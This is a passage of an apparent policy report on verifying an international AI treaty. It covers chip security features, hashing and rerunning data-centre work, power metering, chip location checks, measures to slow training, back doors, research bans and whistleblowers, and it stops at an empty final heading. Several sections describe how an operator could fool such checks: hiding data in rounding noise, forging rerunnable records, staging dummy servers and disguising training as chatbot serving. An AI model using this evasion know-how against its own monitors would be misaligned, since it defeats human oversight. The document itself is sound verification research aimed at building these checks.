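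## Can hardware prove what declared chips are doing?

Chip-use verification is meant to establish what a state's declared chips are doing, which counting them does not show. For example, inspectors want to know that a data centre that reports running a chatbot is not also training a banned model. The state owns the building, employs the staff and controls the power supply, so the evidence has to be hard for it to fake. The evidence must also be of little use to a foreign spy, because the state wants to keep its models, its customers' data and any military work secret.

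Hardware cannot yet reliably prove what declared chips are doing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not then verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed harsh conditions, in which algorithms improve fast, developers can spread training across small sites at little cost, and treaties cover even the AI that armies and intelligence agencies use in secret. A closed, AI-entrenched state would probably present all of these problems.

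### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, and a cheater would have to get past all of them. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone if governments built it fully.

| Layer | What it observes | What governments would need | Readiness in 2025 | What inspectors have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data a chip handles | Much more secure chips | On sale in versions that attackers could probably defeat | The chip's designer and manufacturer |
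| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Taps, and software to interpret the data | Interpretation unsolved | Devices that both sides have examined |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Sensors, sealed enclosures and a secure place to analyse readings | Several unsolved technical problems | Devices that both sides have examined |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Safe channels and regular meetings with staff | Could start soon | That some accomplices are disloyal |
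| Staff interviews | What staff reveal by accident | Access to staff and agreed questions | Could start soon | That accomplices cannot all lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies' reports, intercepted messages and hacked files | Little that is new | Already operating | The agency that reports the findings |

The three layers that depend on people need the least new technology, but they are also the easiest for a closed state to suppress. The remaining option is to verify compliance through the equipment.

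The chip itself offers the most detailed view of what it is doing. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or attached to a chip that reports or limits its location or use. The two most relevant here are secure boot and Confidential Computing. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, and it can protect a secret key that the chip uses to sign messages. The approved software could then sign a certificate for every job, recording which code and data produced which model. Confidential Computing lets several parties supply encrypted data that only an agreed program can read. Inspectors could use it to test a model without seeing the model or showing its owner the test questions. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have all built or announced versions, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried the technique with the AI company Anthropic.

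Chipmakers designed these features mainly to keep out hackers, and a government that owns the chips is a much stronger opponent. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also notes that the H100's version of Confidential Computing did not work across several chips at once, whereas a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would fix this.

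Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them for security alone. MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods argues that a monitoring computer attached to an AI chip may be easier to secure because its job is less demanding. Network taps would copy data that chips exchange. Data moves between individual chips at terabytes per second, over proprietary connections that are very hard to tap. Between servers it moves at around 100 gigabytes per second, which is more manageable but would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap could keep only a sample. Nobody has yet worked out how to tell from such a sample that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else.

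### Rerunning a sample of the work

The most direct way to test an operator's claim about what its chips did is to rerun part of the claimed work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes how to record the work so that the operator cannot secretly change the record. Combining this record with the reruns that Baker and colleagues propose would give the following check.

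1. A device on the cables into and out of the data centre computes a hash of each record of what went in and what came out. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from the data. Nobody can reconstruct the data from it, but changing the data would change the hash.
2. The inspectors receive the hashes and note the time. The operator keeps the full records. If it alters one later, the record will no longer match its hash.
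3. The inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching records to a secure computing facility that both sides trust.
4. The facility confirms that each record matches its hash, then repeats the computation. For a chatbot, it gives the declared model the same prompts and compares the answers. For a permitted training run, it starts from one saved copy of the model and repeats the training up to the next saved copy.
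5. The facility tells the inspectors which results failed to match, without showing them the data. It can also test whether the declared work was allowed.

The odds of catching false records follow the same arithmetic as random checks for missing chips. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsifies one record in a thousand. If one record in a hundred is false, 300 checks give a 95% chance. The number of checks needed does not depend on the total number of records, so a very large data centre needs no bigger a sample than a small one.

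If a site has 20,000 H100-equivalents and each record represents about the same amount of work, one false record in a thousand corresponds to the output of 20 chips. Those chips would take about 19 months to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Rerunning a few thousand records would therefore be a strong check, as long as every false record fails when the facility reruns it.

That condition is hard to meet because even when the operator is honest, chips do not always produce identical answers. Tiny rounding errors depend on the order in which the chips do the arithmetic. Inspectors have to tolerate these small differences, and a dishonest operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues consider this the largest remaining leak in their design. It may be fixable, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software in April 2026 that makes a large model's computations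 exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

An operator might also invent a record that reruns correctly but describes work it never did, to account for chips that were busy with something else. Inspectors could make such forgeries harder by requiring training to use starting values and a data order that they can verify are random. Baker and colleagues report only limited experimental tests of these defences.

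Sampling cannot find work that the operator left out of the records. Cankaya and colleagues try to make such work useless by stopping its results from leaving through the cables. Someone could still carry a disk out of the building, so their design also needs physical monitoring of the whole site, which they leave to others. They have not yet built the device, but they expect that a small team of engineers could produce a demonstration in a few months.

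### Looking for work that nobody recorded

Inspectors could use power meters to look for undeclared work. They would rerun some of the declared jobs, estimate from those how much electricity all the declared jobs should have used, and compare the estimate with the meter reading. A much higher reading would suggest that the chips had also done something else.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation would be consistent with a given set of power readings, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. Using measurements from Nvidia's older A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16, meaning the readings alone could not rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's entire declared capacity. An operator that had to match the expected energy use could still hide work equal to at least 0.41 of that capacity. The fraction fell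 to 0.059 when inspectors could rerun the declared work and the operator faced the tightest restrictions.

That best case is a great improvement, but its value depends on the size of the site. If the same fraction held at a data centre with 20,000 H100-equivalents, the meters could miss the work of 1,180 of them, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten days. At a site with 100, they could miss about six, which would take more than five years to reach the same total. The uncertainty grows with the data centre while the treaty's limit stays fixed, so metering is a poor way to enforce a low limit at a very large site. It would work better for an agreement that only needed to detect the diversion of half a data centre.

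Finer sensors may help. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip, taken with equipment from the company Amodo Design. The recordings include periods when training was hidden within ordinary service to users, which is the kind of cheating inspectors would need to recognise.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require the owner to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot adequately verify, and inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. Confirming that a chip is idle is much easier than determining what a busy one is doing, but a regime that governs through AI would find it hard to keep many chips idle.

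### A computing facility that both sides trust

Rerunning secret work requires computers that neither side can manipulate alone. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting state supply, guard and run the computers, while the inspected state controls everything around them. The inspected state could block radio signals, limit the data that leaves and search the operators on their way out. The inspectors could then trust the results, and the inspected state could make sure that nothing else got out.

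Harack and colleagues build their main scheme around a larger version of this, which they call a mutually verified data centre. Simple, narrow-purpose devices in ordinary data centres would gather evidence, and the shared facility would run the confidential analysis. They discuss putting the facility in a neutral place, so a closed state would not have to let foreign computers operate on its territory. The inspectors would also keep the facility if the regime later expelled them. However, the regime would have to let samples of its most sensitive records leave the country.

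Equipment at the inspected site needs protection too. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it but doesn't keep them out, so inspectors have to come back and examine at least a random sample. A tamper-proof enclosure would prevent the tampering, but is much harder to build. Cameras can record what happens between visits, and the IAEA already uses cameras in tamper-evident housings to watch nuclear material.

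Inspectors can be deceived even when they visit in person. In the Supermicro smuggling case, American prosecutors allege that the defendants set up dummy servers for inspectors, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, after shipping the real ones to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. A government with its own engineers and police could stage a far more convincing deception than a few businessmen could. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, not just read its labels. A running chip can also prove its identity by signing a message with its secret key.

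### Checking where a chip is

A chip can also help inspectors work out where it is. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server's message within ten milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km from the server. The chip signs its answer with its secret key, which stops another machine from answering for it. Several servers in known places can narrow the area further. According to Reuters, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress expected this method to identify the country a chip was in.

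The method is fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and a server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have already made a basic version work on H100s. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks its in-house AI chips in a similar way (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

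Avellar and Grunewald include location verification among methods that would take about a year to be ready, while Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years, or less than one if the chip already has a secure monitor attached. The estimates may differ because they assume different adversaries. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, so a check that some people evade is still useful, but a treaty needs one that holds up against a government. MIRI warns that existing chips could not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the secret key and faking a location.

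A chip's location also matters less under a treaty than under export controls. An American official wants to know whether a chip has ended up in China, but an inspector in a closed state already knows the chips are in the country and needs to know whether any have moved from a declared building to a hidden one a few miles away. A server inside each declared site would locate chips more precisely, but the state would control the network around it. A chip's location doesn't show what it is computing, either. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that Nvidia's existing identity checks confirm which software a chip is running but not where it is.

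American law may soon require location checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not been diverted. A House committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a physicist and congressman who is one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

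By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, along with two others, one of which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. They had not yet published the final text (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The version the House committee passed gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose between signal checks and other methods, including "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that audits need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move the evidence before the auditors arrive.

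### Cheaper measures while better ones are in development

Governments that wanted limits quickly could make training difficult without proving exactly what every chip was doing. The chips in a training run constantly send each other updates to the model, while chips answering users' questions exchange far less data. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* assesses five such measures, most of which exploit this difference.

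| Measure | What it would do | Could governments have it ready with a year's notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the fast cables between server racks | Cut the flow of data from about 400 gigabytes a second to 100 megabytes | Yes |
| Fitting devices that limit each rack's traffic | Cut it to about 100 kilobytes a second | Yes |
| Rerunning a sample of outputs | Show that most of the traffic really comes from the declared model | Probably |
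| Wiping memory at intervals | Delete any hidden model before it can make much progress | Perhaps not |
| Accounting for nearly all computing or memory | Leave little capacity for hidden work | Probably, but nobody has shown a robust version |

This could slow training greatly. A 10-gigabyte update takes a fortieth of a second to cross the fast cables, but would take about 28 hours at 100 kilobytes a second. A training run that needed a thousand such updates in sequence would spend more than three years sending them. Ordinary chatbot use would continue, since text takes up little space.

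To wipe a cluster's memory, inspectors would have the chips fill it with random data generated from an agreed starting number. They would then ask for pieces of that data at short notice. A chip that had kept something else in its memory would have to recalculate the missing pieces and would answer too slowly. The test has to be very thorough, because a small hidden model might occupy only 0.005% of a rack's memory.

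Developers have already found ways to train with much less communication, though, and the same analysis concludes that existing prototypes would probably barely slow them down. It expects that banned training would be delayed by at least a year if inspectors could meet any one of three stricter standards: accounting for more than 95% of the computing, wiping memory every few minutes, or rerunning outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden data. Kimpson and colleagues' best result from power readings would account for about 94% of the computing, just short of the first standard. A later addition to the analysis is more hopeful and predicts prototypes of some of these measures within a few months.

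A year's delay would be valuable if governments used it to install something better. MIRI suggests chips that can run models but cannot train them. These chips would need a new design. The delay could be much shorter if AI systems were already inventing new training methods, since all of these measures depend on how training works now.

Some stopgaps would also be easier for a secretive government to accept. An inspector can see that a cable is missing without learning anything about the models on either side of it. But technicians could put the cables back soon after the inspectors left.

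### Back doors and home-made chips

A closed state might distrust the equipment as much as the inspectors distrust the state. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors (hidden ways to access or control a device) in its H20 chip. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely.

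Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that checking a chip's location by signal delay requires neither. But Nvidia sees tracking and back doors as the same commercial problem, because foreign customers who do not trust its chips may buy someone else's. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that the draft Chip Security Act prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. The bill leaves more invasive controls, such as slowing chips down, to a later study, which is unlikely to reassure Beijing.

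Beijing had an interest in promoting Chinese chips, so its complaint may have been partly commercial, but the underlying worry is reasonable. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique could give sufficient assurance that a highly capable adversary had not tampered with a chip during design or manufacture. Inspectors would have just as much reason to distrust chips the closed state made for itself.

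The main reply is to do the verification outside the AI chip. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple devices, with published designs that the two sides might develop together. Each side could watch the manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. The inspected state could also keep the devices off the internet and limit what they send.

Cankaya and colleagues go further by not relying on any processor that both sides have to trust. Their design uses optical splitters, pieces of glass that divide the light in a fibre between two paths. One path carries the hashes to the inspectors, and the other carries an identical copy to the inspected state, which can confirm that nothing else is leaving. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can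 use its choice of number to send a hidden message.

This answers much of the complaint about back doors, and taps and meters can monitor a Chinese chip as well as an American one. Rerunning work from domestically made chips is harder. The inspectors could use the same chips in their own facility, but those chips might contain back doors. Baker and colleagues suggest having the operator convert its programs to run on the inspectors' hardware, then comparing the results. Simulating the chip in software would also work for very small samples, though one expert they interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

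Whatever devices are used, the regime still controls the building. If it expels the inspectors, the cameras and seals stop being useful, and the operator can refuse to hand over the records behind the hashes. The treaty could define that refusal as a violation, which would at least give a clear warning. To keep control after an expulsion, inspectors would need chips that stop working unless they receive regular permission. Baker and colleagues describe such chips, but making them tamper-proof is still a major technical challenge. The chips would also let outsiders shut down computers that the regime might need to police its own population, and China has accused Nvidia of hiding this kind of switch. Requiring several countries to approve any shutdown would make abuse less likely, but it would do little to reassure a government that expects hostility from all of them. A milder version would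 let the state issue the permissions itself while inspectors watched, but the inspectors would have no control once they had left.

The monitoring devices reveal nothing about chips that the state never declared. A tap records only the cables it is attached to, and a meter measures only the building it is in. Chips that need permission to run are a partial exception, because a hidden one would eventually stop working. That helps only if the manufacturer built in the lock, which excludes the chips that exist today and any that a state makes without a lock in its own factories.

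## Can a ban on AI research be checked?

Better training methods weaken any limit on compute, and they would help a state with hidden chips even if it never obtained more. MIRI's draft treaty therefore bans some research as well as large training runs.

### How much a fixed stock of chips gains each year

Researchers measure this progress by how much less compute a model of a given ability needs each year. Older studies, such as those listed in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), put the gain at around threefold a year, the figure the draft treaty relies on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The high-end estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might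 Actually be 60× per Year*, is for how quickly the compute needed to match existing models has fallen.

If the gain is *r*-fold a year, then after *t* years *N* chips can do what would take *N* × *r*^*t* chips with today's methods. The table applies this to 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents. It also shows how soon a model that now needs 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's ban threshold, would need only 10^22 FLOP, below which the treaty has no oversight.

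| Gain per year | Basis | What 10,000 chips are worth after three years | Time for 10^24 FLOP to shrink to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the February 2026 range | 80,000 chips | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | Figure behind the draft treaty | 270,000 | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | Best guess in February 2026 | 10 million | 2 years |
| 50-fold | High end of the same range | 1.25 billion | 1.2 years |

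The last row is hard to believe, and even the rate of tenfold a year looks suspicious. Epoch AI notes that a tenfold rate would imply a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models' designs are not that different. Much of the gain may come from better training data, including text written by larger models. One small model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the ability of the model it was trained to imitate, for about 3% of the training compute. A covert project could use the same method with any existing model it had a copy of, but the method is much better for catching up with that model than for overtaking it.

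The table also assumes that the hidden project learns of every advance. If research stopped everywhere else, the project would have to make those advances itself.

### How much computing the research needs

If AI research took a great many chips, limits on chips would stop it without a separate ban. Barnett (2025), working at MIRI, tested whether it does in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 advances in pre-training, the main stage of training, that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models with well-documented methods. For each advance, he read the original paper, added up the operations in its experiments and worked out the speed of the hardware.

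The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. Nine of the 36 advances needed almost no computing to validate, many because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36.

A member of MIRI's technical governance team later applied the draft treaty's limits to the same data. About two-thirds of the advances used less hardware than 16 H100s, the size at which a cluster must be registered, and about two-thirds used less than 10^22 FLOP. Perfect enforcement of the chip limits would therefore have blocked only about a third of the advances.

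These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the true amounts were higher. The requirements are also growing, and on Barnett's trend the typical advance in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. But he expects researchers with fewer chips to run smaller experiments and look for ideas that need less computing.

Counting advances also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute different advances saved. They swapped out components of small models one at a time, and compared Transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, an older design. An earlier study had estimated a total saving of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but at small scale they could account for less than 100-fold.

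But the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. They extrapolated to the scale of 2023 models and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

A test that uses little compute can miss a method that is far more valuable at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that might halve the compute needed at 10^15 FLOP but cut it a thousandfold at 10^25. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

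The two sets of findings are compatible. Inventing the Transformer took little compute, but nobody could see its full value until developers had trained much larger versions. A covert project could come up with ideas using a handful of chips, but it would need many more chips to learn which ideas mattered.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because "2023 scale" in the extrapolation means 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, barely above the level where the treaty's oversight begins. A hidden stock of 10,000 H100s could run a test of that size in under an hour. The need for scale would hold back a project with a few dozen chips much more than one with thousands. The extrapolation also goes far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had only 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

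### Deciding what to ban

MIRI's team concedes that it has not yet defined restricted research precisely enough to enforce a ban.

FlashAttention, one of the 36 advances, shows the difficulty. It does a standard calculation faster without changing the result, which lowers the cost of both running a permitted chatbot and training a banned model. Work on data poses the same problem. A company that prepares better text for a narrow medical model is practising skills it could also use to improve a general one.

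In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) would ideally confine the ban to research that raises general capabilities. But inspectors would then often have to judge what a project was for, and Soviet laboratories exploited that kind of test to pass off weapons work as vaccine research. A ban would also have to cover approaches to AI that nobody has invented yet. Governments could avoid these problems by not restricting research, but Barnett thinks they would probably need some restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

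### Watching researchers, laboratories and code

MIRI's team has suggested several ways to check a ban. The simplest is to keep track of the people who could break it. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and the group that matters most may number in the hundreds. One member of the team has a gut estimate that if the top 500 researchers stopped, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate. If that means a third on a logarithmic scale, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would become about 2.2-fold. After three years, 10,000 hidden chips would then be equivalent to 100,000 chips running today's algorithms, instead of 10 million.

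Barnett argues that there are so few top researchers that a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. This argument is more convincing for a country where colleagues and reporters can ask where someone has gone. A closed state would have to give inspectors a list of its researchers and their employers, and let inspectors meet the researchers regularly. Inspectors could check the list against old papers and conference programmes, but the list would go out of date. Ten years into an agreement, the most important researchers might be people who were students when it began, and a regime that controlled publication could hide their names.

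Another proposal would place auditors inside the laboratories. A company such as OpenAI would switch from building new models to finding uses for existing ones, and a few American and Chinese auditors would stay on site to confirm the switch. MIRI cites the American nuclear industry as a precedent, where each power plant has two resident government inspectors. But those inspectors work for the plant's own government. A closed state would have to let foreigners read code and internal messages at its most valuable companies, which is far more access than the Soviet Union gave the Americans who lived outside its missile plant.

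Auditors would also see only the laboratories that the state acknowledged. Barnett expects that governments unwilling to open their military data centres may be equally unwilling to open classified research programmes. This is a problem even if no such programme exists, because the other parties still need to confirm that none does.

The remaining proposal is a list of approved training methods. Anyone training a model with more than 10^22 FLOP would hand over the code, and inspectors would check, probably with software, that it used only methods on the list. At first the list would include all the major known techniques. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research, so nobody could test a new idea at scale on monitored chips without risking detection.

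This check would require less access to a closed state, because inspectors would need to see its code but not its people. They would still have to confirm that the chips ran the code they had seen, which no one can yet do reliably. The list would also have to cover data, since a project could make large gains by feeding better text to an approved algorithm. The check would have no effect on hidden chips, and a hidden stock of 10,000 H100s could run about 12,500 tests of 10^22 FLOP in a year.

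### When AI does the research

Checks on people can verify a ban on AI research only while that research needs people. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. The files of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. If a state already had a model that could do AI research, it could keep a copy and use it to develop better algorithms. The draft treaty allows existing models to keep running and exempts the smallest clusters, so it works only if no existing model can do AI research.

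Some recent evidence suggests this condition may not hold for long. Between August and October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

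Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also said at the end of November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An interview with an executive is weaker evidence than METR's review of internal data.

Evidence also suggests that AI cannot yet work without people. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, to see whether they could automate its staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the verdict in October was "not yet". Epoch AI studies AI rather than building it, so this is only indirect evidence about a covert project's work.

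These results suggest that AI speeds up human researchers but cannot yet replace them. This already weakens checks on people, because a covert project needs half as many researchers if each gets twice as much done. If research were fully automated, the project would still need chips to run its AI researchers and test their ideas, so finding hidden chips would become even more important.

METR's work at Anthropic also shows how hard it would be to inspect research. Anthropic invited METR in and showed it private data, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. Inspectors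 in a closed state would face the same trade-off between transparency and security, with a less willing host.

### Whether to publish or keep secrets

The people who discussed *AI 2040: Plan A* disagreed about whether research under an agreement should be public. Plan A slows work on better algorithms but requires openness about the ideas. Publication would show all governments roughly what a covert project could know, which would help them estimate what it could do with a given number of chips. But it would also give the project that knowledge without it having to do the research.

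One critic wanted penalties for sharing new results, security clearances for researchers, and American and Chinese officials stationed permanently in each other's laboratories. The critic argued that AI has advanced largely because researchers shared their discoveries freely, as Google did with the Transformer, and cited American limits on publishing military radar research as evidence that such restrictions can last. One Plan A author was open to the idea if governments had the will, but worried that secrecy would leave the public less able to judge the risks.

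Another participant asked what would happen if the two governments alone knew of an extremely efficient algorithm. Each could run it in secret, and neither could tell whether the other had. The agreement would survive only if both feared the technology too much to use it even unobserved, which requires much more fear than signing does. The critic conceded that the situation would be very dangerous, but still preferred it to publication because it would give people more time.

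A closed state would have an advantage whether governments relied on open publication or on exchanges of officials. If others published, it could read their papers and keep its own discoveries secret, so outsiders could infer from the public literature only the minimum that its covert project knew. If governments exchanged officials, its own officials would learn from foreign laboratories, while visiting officials would see only the sites it had declared.

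Researchers at MIRI have considered a way to reduce this uncertainty without publishing anything. An international authority could give a closely supervised team as many chips as it thought a covert project had, and see how far the team got. The result would depend on a very uncertain guess about how many chips were hidden. The team might also build the system that the agreement was meant to prevent.

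A contributor to the Plan A scenario preferred to let research continue and restrict the supply of chips much more severely, guessing that this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. Inspectors would then not have to police research. The plan is most promising if large gains need large computers. If they come mainly from better data, a closed state with 10,000 hidden chips could keep benefiting from them for as long as the chips lasted.

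## Who would tell the outside world?

If inspectors cannot find hidden chips or banned research themselves, they may depend on someone inside the project to talk, as Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek did about Soviet biological weapons. Informants also helped to expose secret programmes in Iraq and Iran, though outsiders already knew a good deal about both.

### Iraq in 1995 and Iran in 2002

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's banned weapons programmes before he fled to Jordan on 8 August 1995. By then the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which was responsible for disarming Iraq, had largely uncovered the biological programme without him. In autumn 1994 it had tried to account for all the growth media (nutrients for culturing bacteria) that Iraq had acquired. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2016), this work and a series of inspections and interviews convinced UNSCOM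 that Iraq had produced biological weapons. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents in bulk, but not putting them into weapons.

Kamel's defection changed Iraq's behaviour before he had told inspectors much. The Independent reported at the time that Iraq was hurrying to hand over information before he did. Iraq also admitted that its earlier declarations had been deliberately misleading. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records its three-hour interview with Kamel in Amman on 22 August. The inspectors supplied many of the facts about biological weapons themselves. When their chairman suggested that Iraq had filled 25 missile warheads, Kamel simply agreed. He also gave them new leads, saying that Saddam's Special Guards were hiding two missile launchers and computer disks about the nuclear programme, and that weapons staff had taken documents home.

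Some of what Kamel said was wrong or doubtful. He denied that Iraq had started a crash programme in 1990 to build a bomb from uranium under international safeguards, though Iraq had just admitted it. He also said that Iraq had destroyed its biological and chemical weapons. He seems to have been broadly right, since investigators found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. But a British intelligence official told the Iraq Inquiry that there was some doubt whether he was in a position to know about the chemical weapons. The same official said that Kamel's account of an organised deception had strongly influenced how Britain treated Iraq afterwards.

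It is hard to say how close Iraq was to escaping further scrutiny. The journalist Robin Wright told PBS that many inspectors had been ready to report that Iraq had given up most of its weapons. Her account doesn't fit UNSCOM's firm conclusions about the biological programme, though it may describe what some inspectors thought about other weapons.

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, argues that the United States already knew about it. Partly from satellite images and Iran's purchases, American analysts had suspected for about a year that the site was a uranium enrichment plant, and the United States had given the IAEA its coordinates around June. The exiles wrongly described it as a fuel factory. Lewis thinks they were publicizing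 American findings that someone had leaked to them, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?* reports a widespread belief that their source was Israeli intelligence.

The United States had a human source, but he worked for one of Iran's suppliers. Lewis cites a book by the journalist Ron Suskind, which reports that American intelligence had recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. A foreign supplier can reveal a programme without living under the regime that runs it. A state that makes its own AI chips would have fewer foreign suppliers who could do this.

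### What current proposals offer whistleblowers

Nuclear safeguards agreements do not protect informants from their own governments. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to fill that gap for AI. It would cover employees, officials, contractors and suppliers who report violations in good faith, along with relatives put at risk. Governments would be barred from dismissing, prosecuting, threatening or imprisoning them, and confidentiality contracts could not be used to silence them. Whistleblowers could report anonymously through secure channels, and other countries would offer them and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit.

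The asylum provisions have precedents. A 1949 American law let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists and other specialists. Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers, but they warn that governments might see this as bribing their citizens to defect.

Some insiders might talk without being paid, because they fear what they are building. Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at the RAND Corporation, expects to find this motive among potential spies. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, he writes that many people working on AI have mixed feelings about it, and that some care more about the danger to humanity than about which country wins.

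These protections would be much weaker in a closed, AI-entrenched state. The draft makes mistreating a whistleblower a violation in itself, but a government that is already hiding a data centre has little reason to respect that rule, and outsiders might never learn that it had arrested one. Asylum helps only people who can leave the country. A regime could refuse to let an engineer travel with his children, or punish the relatives who stayed behind. The draft provides for interviews with researchers but lets their own government oversee the interviews, so a researcher might have to report a secret project in front of an official.

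Even leaving the country may not protect a defector. Kamel was safe in Jordan, but he and his brother returned to Iraq in early 1996 after pleas from their family and assurances from Baghdad. Saddam's secret services killed them both, according to Asia Times (2003).

### How AI makes talking more dangerous

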